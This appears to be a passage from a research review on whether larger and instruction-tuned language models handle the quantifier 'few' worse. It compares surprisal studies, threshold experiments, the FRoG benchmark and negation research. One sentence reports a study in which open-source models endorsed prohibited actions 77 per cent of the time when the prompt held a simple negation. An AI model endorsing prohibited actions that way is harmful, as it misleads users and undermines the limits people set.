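The findings of Michaelov and Bergen and those of Gupta can both be true because they measure different things. Changing "most" to "few" can shift a model's probabilities in the right direction without reversing which word it prefers. Two invented models show how the scores can move in opposite directions, again in bits:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
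|---|---|---|
| "mail" after "most", then after "few" | 10.0, then 9.8 | 3, then 4 |
| "oil" after "most", then after "few" | 9.5, then 9.6 | 10, then 9 |
| Preferred word after "few" | oil | mail |
| Original few-type test | right | wrong |
| Swap test | 0 of 2 right | 2 of 2 right |

The smaller model happens to assign "oil" a slightly higher probability than "mail" in both contexts, so it passes the original few-type test even though "few" shifts both probabilities the wrong way. In the larger model, "few" shifts the probabilities the right way, but the model still fails because it strongly favors "mail" to begin with.

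The lead of "mail" over "oil" is the surprisal of "oil" minus the surprisal of "mail". In the larger model it is 7 bits after "most" and 5 after "few". In general:

lead after "few" = lead after "most" − shift

The shift is the number of bits by which "few" makes "mail" more surprising, plus the number by which it makes "oil" less surprising. Here it is 1 + 1 = 2 bits. A model that gets both words right on the swap test must have a positive shift but, as with the squirrels, its preference reverses only if the shift is larger than the lead. If the lead grows faster than the shift as models get larger, few-type accuracy can fall while swap test scores improve. Neither paper reports the leads or shifts, though anyone could calculate them from the released probabilities.

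It can therefore be true both that larger models choose the typical word after "few" more often and that "few" moves their probabilities in the right direction more often. Collacciani and colleagues' finding that whole-sentence surprisal barely changes with the quantifier is consistent with both. The evidence does not support the stronger conclusion that larger models understand "few" less well, or Gupta's corresponding conclusion about "most".

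Gupta also suggests that understanding quantifiers may matter less for understanding language than researchers had thought. He argues that models do well on other benchmarks without it, and that people in the 2010 experiment also kept preferring the typical word. But that preference appeared in their N400 responses, and their plausibility ratings show that they had understood "few" by the end of the sentence.

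How useful a shift is without a reversal depends on what the model is used for. A program that uses the probabilities themselves, for example to estimate how surprising a reader will find a word, can benefit from a small shift in the right direction. But if a program always picks the more probable of "mail" and "oil" to finish "few postmen carry", a shift without a reversal won't change what it writes.

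## Tests of later, larger and instruction-tuned models

GPT-3, the largest model in the quantifier study, dates from 2020. There are three separate questions about later models: whether they still do badly with "few", whether larger ones still do worse than smaller ones, and whether training a model to follow instructions or asking it a direct question helps. A family of models could, for example, do badly at every size, or improve with size and still score below chance.

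The most direct evidence would come from running the 960 original sentences through recent models. No such study from 2025 or 2026 turned up in searches, although one may exist. The latest rerun found dates from 2024 and used models from 2023, so it does not cover current models. All the more recent evidence comes from related tasks.

### The original sentences in Llama-2 and Mistral

Collacciani and colleagues took 240 sentences from the 2010 experiment and removed the quantifiers. Half had a typical ending, such as "postmen carry mail", and half an atypical one, such as "smugglers transport umbrellas". They labelled the typical sentences "most" and the atypical ones "few", in line with the plausibility ratings from 2010. They added sentences from other sources, each with its own expected quantifier, for a total of 1,837. They put "no", "few", "some", "most" and "all" in front of every sentence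 and measured the surprisal of each version. Their models included GPT-2 XL, which was also in the original study, and the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 and Mistral.

A model that accounts for the quantifier should assign "smugglers transport umbrellas" the lowest surprisal when it follows "few". But sentences labelled "no" or "few" had high surprisal whichever quantifier came first, probably because their words rarely appear together. Llama-2 and Mistral behaved much like GPT-2 XL, though averaging over the whole sentence may again have hidden an effect on the final word.

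Collacciani and colleagues suspected that surprisal resembles an online measure, such as the N400, and that a direct question would be closer to an offline rating. They therefore asked the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-2 and Mistral to pick the most truthful of the five versions of each sentence:

| Expected quantifier | Number of sentences | Llama-2 chose it | Mistral chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
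| no | 500 | 27.8% | 69.0% |
| few | 120 | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| some | 500 | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| most | 217 | 19.8% | 0.0% |
| all | 500 | 0.0% | 15.8% |

Random choice would be right 20 per cent of the time. Llama-2 chose "few" for 11 of the 120 atypical sentences and Mistral for none. But Mistral never chose "most" where it was expected either, so its zero for "few" isn't evidence of a special difficulty with few-type quantifiers.

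Both models overused "some", but this is defensible because "some" is the safest answer to a question about truth. If all whales are mammals, then some whales are mammals. The label "few" is also questionable, because the 2010 ratings covered only most-type and few-type versions of these sentences, not all five quantifiers. "No smugglers transport umbrellas" and "some smugglers transport umbrellas" are both at least as easy to defend as the version with "few".

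Although both models rarely gave the expected word, their answers depended on how plausible the claim was. As the sentences went from impossible claims to necessary truths, the models gave "no" and "few" less often and "most" and "all" more often.

The experiment shows that two small models from 2023 still did poorly with "few" on this task. It can't show whether performance falls as models get larger, because it used only one size of Llama-2 and one of Mistral. Asking a model how plausible "few postmen carry mail" and "few postmen carry oil" are would be closer to the 2010 ratings.

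### Judging "few" from a count

Another experiment from 2024 tested "few" without odd combinations of words. The researchers told people and models, for example, that 234 of 500 balls were yellow, and asked whether few balls were yellow. They asked the same about "many", "more than half" and "less than half". For each quantifier they calculated a threshold, the share of yellow balls at which the majority answer changed. The human threshold for "few" was 39.5 per cent, below which most participants agreed that few of the balls were yellow.

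The researchers asked fifteen models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o, the same questions. On the two negative quantifiers, "few" and "less than half", models with fewer than 10 billion parameters were clearly further from the human thresholds than larger models. The researchers called this contrary to the inverse scaling result.

The trend runs the other way, but the two results are compatible because this task has no typical word. People don't expect balls to be yellow the way they expect postmen to carry mail, so "few" has no strong association to overcome. A larger model could be more accurate than a smaller one about what share "few" describes and still predict "mail" after "few postmen carry".

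The size comparison also has weaknesses. Only Llama-3 had versions both above and below 10 billion parameters. The Mistral and InternLM models were all smaller than that and the Qwen-2.5 models were all larger, so differences between families may explain part of the gap. The small models without instruction tuning did about as badly as a program that gives the same answer to every question, so they may have been unable to do the task at all, whatever they had learned about "few".

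As a proportion of the total, the human threshold for "few" stayed about the same whether there were ten balls or a thousand, but in five of the fifteen models, including larger ones such as GPT-4 Turbo and the instruction-tuned Llama-3 70B, it fell as the total rose. These models may have treated "few" partly as a fixed number, so 100 balls was too many to count as "few" even out of a thousand.

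Montero, Moskvina and colleagues (2025) tested how people and models match quantifiers to amounts. In *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, they showed 240 people and five models images of black squares and white circles, and asked them to estimate the share of squares and choose a quantifier to describe it. Two of the models, o4-mini and GLM-4.6V, were reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. They estimated the share better than the three ordinary instruction-tuned models, so some apparent trouble with quantifiers may be trouble with counting.

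The reasoning models from 2025 counted better, but they still used quantifiers differently from people. People's use of "most" peaked when 91 to 100 per cent of the shapes were squares, while the models' use peaked somewhere between 51 and 70 per cent. The English version of the test offered "a few", not "few". "A few farmers grow worms" means that some farmers do, while "few farmers grow worms" means that such farmers are rare. The experiment therefore does not show how the models handle few-type quantifiers.

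### Inverse scaling in word problems

*FRoG* (Li, Sun and Liu, 2024) reported inverse scaling on a different kind of quantifier task. FRoG is a set of 2,044 multiple-choice questions made from mathematical word problems. Each question hides one percentage but gives the answer to the original problem, so the model has to work backwards to the percentage and choose the quantifier closest to it. In one example, an employee takes pay cuts of 8 per cent, 14 per cent and an unknown amount, which together reduce her salary by 35.12 per cent. The missing cut is 18 per cent, and the options are "few", "some", "tiny amount" and "small amount". "Few" is the right answer to about a quarter of the questions.

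Eight of the fifteen model families showed inverse scaling, and even models of similar age differed in whether they showed it. On the harder version of the test, where the wrong options are close in meaning to the right one, larger Llama-2 models did worse than smaller ones, while larger Qwen-1.5 and Llama-3 models did better.

Most of the scores were between 15 and 30 per cent, and guessing among four options would give 25 per cent. Many of the downward trends are therefore between scores no better than guessing, where small differences are weak evidence about understanding. Some failures were unrelated to quantifiers. For example, the largest CodeLlama, a model trained further on computer code, mostly wrote code instead of answering the question.

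Li and colleagues also replaced the quantifiers in the options with percentages, which made the questions easier. On average, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters scored 6.8 percentage points lower with quantifiers than with percentages, and larger models scored 16.9 points lower. The bigger drop does not necessarily mean that larger models are worse with quantifiers, because a model that does well with percentages can lose more points. For example, a large model that dropped from 50 to 33 per cent would still score higher than a small one that dropped from 30 to 23.

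It is also doubtful that "few" is a fair answer to many of these questions, because English speakers say "few employees" but not "a pay cut of few". A model with a better command of English therefore has a reason to avoid the option marked correct. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their altered problems may not occur naturally. Their answer key also depends on the average percentage that people attached to each quantifier in an earlier dataset, and "few" is the right answer for hidden figures that average about 15 per cent. The participants in the experiment with the balls accepted "few" for much larger shares. The two results are compatible, since one is an average and the other an upper limit, but a model that has learned the upper limit could lose marks on FRoG for choosing "few" too readily.

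FRoG is evidence that models from 2023 and early 2024 handled quantifiers poorly, and weaker evidence that greater size made them worse. It doesn't replicate Michaelov and Bergen's result, since none of its questions sets "few" against a typical noun.

*Differentiable Fuzzy Inference Layer* (Zhang and Alanwar, 2026) cites the FRoG finding but does not retest it. Zhang and Alanwar trained models on the easier FRoG questions and tested them on the harder ones, so the scores reflect that extra training. They focused mainly on nested quantifiers such as "most of most students", which should mean a smaller share than "most students". After ordinary training on single quantifiers, Qwen2.5-7B got 16.4 per cent of the nested questions right, choosing from eight quantifiers. This suggests a continuing weakness in combining quantifiers, but does not show a trend with model size.

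### Where a decline might reverse

On six of the eleven Prize tasks that Wei and colleagues retested on the PaLM models of 2022, performance fell with size and then rose again, a pattern known as U-shaped scaling. None of the tasks involved few-type quantifiers. The two closest are NeQA, with its negated questions, and Memo Trap, with its altered quotations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each model size, first with the original prompt and then with three kinds of help:

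| Task and prompt | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeQA, original prompt | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 |
| NeQA, one solved example | 53.7 | 54.7 | 32.7 | 61.7 |
| NeQA, one example with its reasoning | 53.7 | 52.7 | 69.3 | 89.0 |
| NeQA, told to think step by step | not tested | 50.0 | 33.7 | 35.3 |
| Memo Trap, original prompt | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
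| Memo Trap, one solved example | 55.1 | 53.1 | 69.7 | 65.9 |
| Memo Trap, one example with its reasoning | 4.5 | 77.1 | 90.4 | 82.5 |
| Memo Trap, told to think step by step | not tested | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

With the original prompt, performance on both tasks was lowest at 62 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues estimate that training took 290 zettaFLOPs for PaLM 62B, 315 for the largest GPT-3 and about 2,530 for PaLM 540B (a zettaFLOP is 10²¹ arithmetic operations). So if predictions after "few" followed the same course, the original study would have stopped near the bottom of the curve. This is only a possibility, because performance may start to recover at a different point in other model families, and predictions after "few" may not follow the pattern for "not".

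Wei and colleagues attribute the fall to a distractor task, as the Prize organisers did for some tasks. The effect of the examples fits this explanation fairly well, since a single solved question shows the model which task to do. When the example included its reasoning, PaLM 540B's score on NeQA rose from 40 to 89 per cent. Simply telling the model to think step by step did not reliably raise scores. Where it lowered them, the models had often produced no reasoning, which made their final answers unstable.

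The same method could work for "few". A researcher might explain in the prompt that squirrels usually gather nuts, so a sentence beginning "Few squirrels gather" should end with something else. But success would show that a model can use "few" after being told that it matters, whereas the original experiment measured what models predict without that help.

Scale also includes the amount of training text, and a model of fixed size can get worse at a task as it trains on more text. To study this, Michaelov and Bergen tested eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training. They used ten of the Prize tasks and two versions of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The largest model got worse during training on eight of the twelve tasks, and on five of those eight the decline was steeper in larger models.

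Michaelov and Bergen did not include their own quantifier sentences. Of the two most closely related tasks, Memo Trap was among the five that showed a clear decline, while NeQA showed no clear pattern across the models. It is therefore hard to guess from related tasks how further training affects predictions after "few". Testing this directly would be easy, because all the Pythia models are public and running all twelve tasks took just under 42 hours on a single graphics processor.

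### Instruction tuning and direct questions

In the experiment with the yellow balls, instruction tuning brought models closer to human judgement. The researchers tested six models both before and after tuning, so size and family were the same in each pair. On FRoG, tuning helped with the easier questions but much less with the harder ones. Tuning seems to help models apply the rough meaning of a quantifier when asked about it, but to help less with choosing between "few" and "small amount".

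*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarizes a 2023 study in which Truong and colleagues tested GPT-Neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT on six sets of negation problems. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, or did worse, and only instruction tuning improved the trend. The quantifier study had tested the same three series. In that study, the largest InstructGPT gained almost nothing on "few", so an improvement with "not" does not guarantee one with few-type quantifiers.

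Tuning has not removed the trouble with negation either. The same 2026 paper cites a study from that year by Elkins and Chun, in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77 per cent of the time when the prompt contained a simple negation.

*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) compared the probabilities that models gave to two answers to a prompt, with and without negation. Most models were almost perfect without negation, and all were significantly worse with it. Llama-3.1, from 2024, gave the right answer the higher probability on only 50.5 per cent of negated prompts. Yet adding the negation shifted the probabilities in a consistent direction across the dataset, which helps to explain how a model can respond to a word and still answer wrongly. The same difference between a shift and a reversal divided Gupta from Michaelov and Bergen, whose tests used "few" rather than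 "not". The result makes it more plausible that newer models also shift their predictions after "few" without always changing the preferred word, though nobody appears to have measured this.

The wording of a prompt can also determine whether a model uses what it has learned about quantifiers. In *VAQUUM* (2025), a study of models that take both images and text, the probability of "few" fell as the number of objects in a picture rose, as it should. But LLaVA-OneVision, one of the models closest to human ratings, no longer resembled them when the prompt was not about amounts. "Few squirrels gather" is also such a prompt, since it contains a quantifier but doesn't ask how many squirrels gather anything. A model that answers questions about "few" correctly may therefore still predict "nuts" when continuing the sentence.
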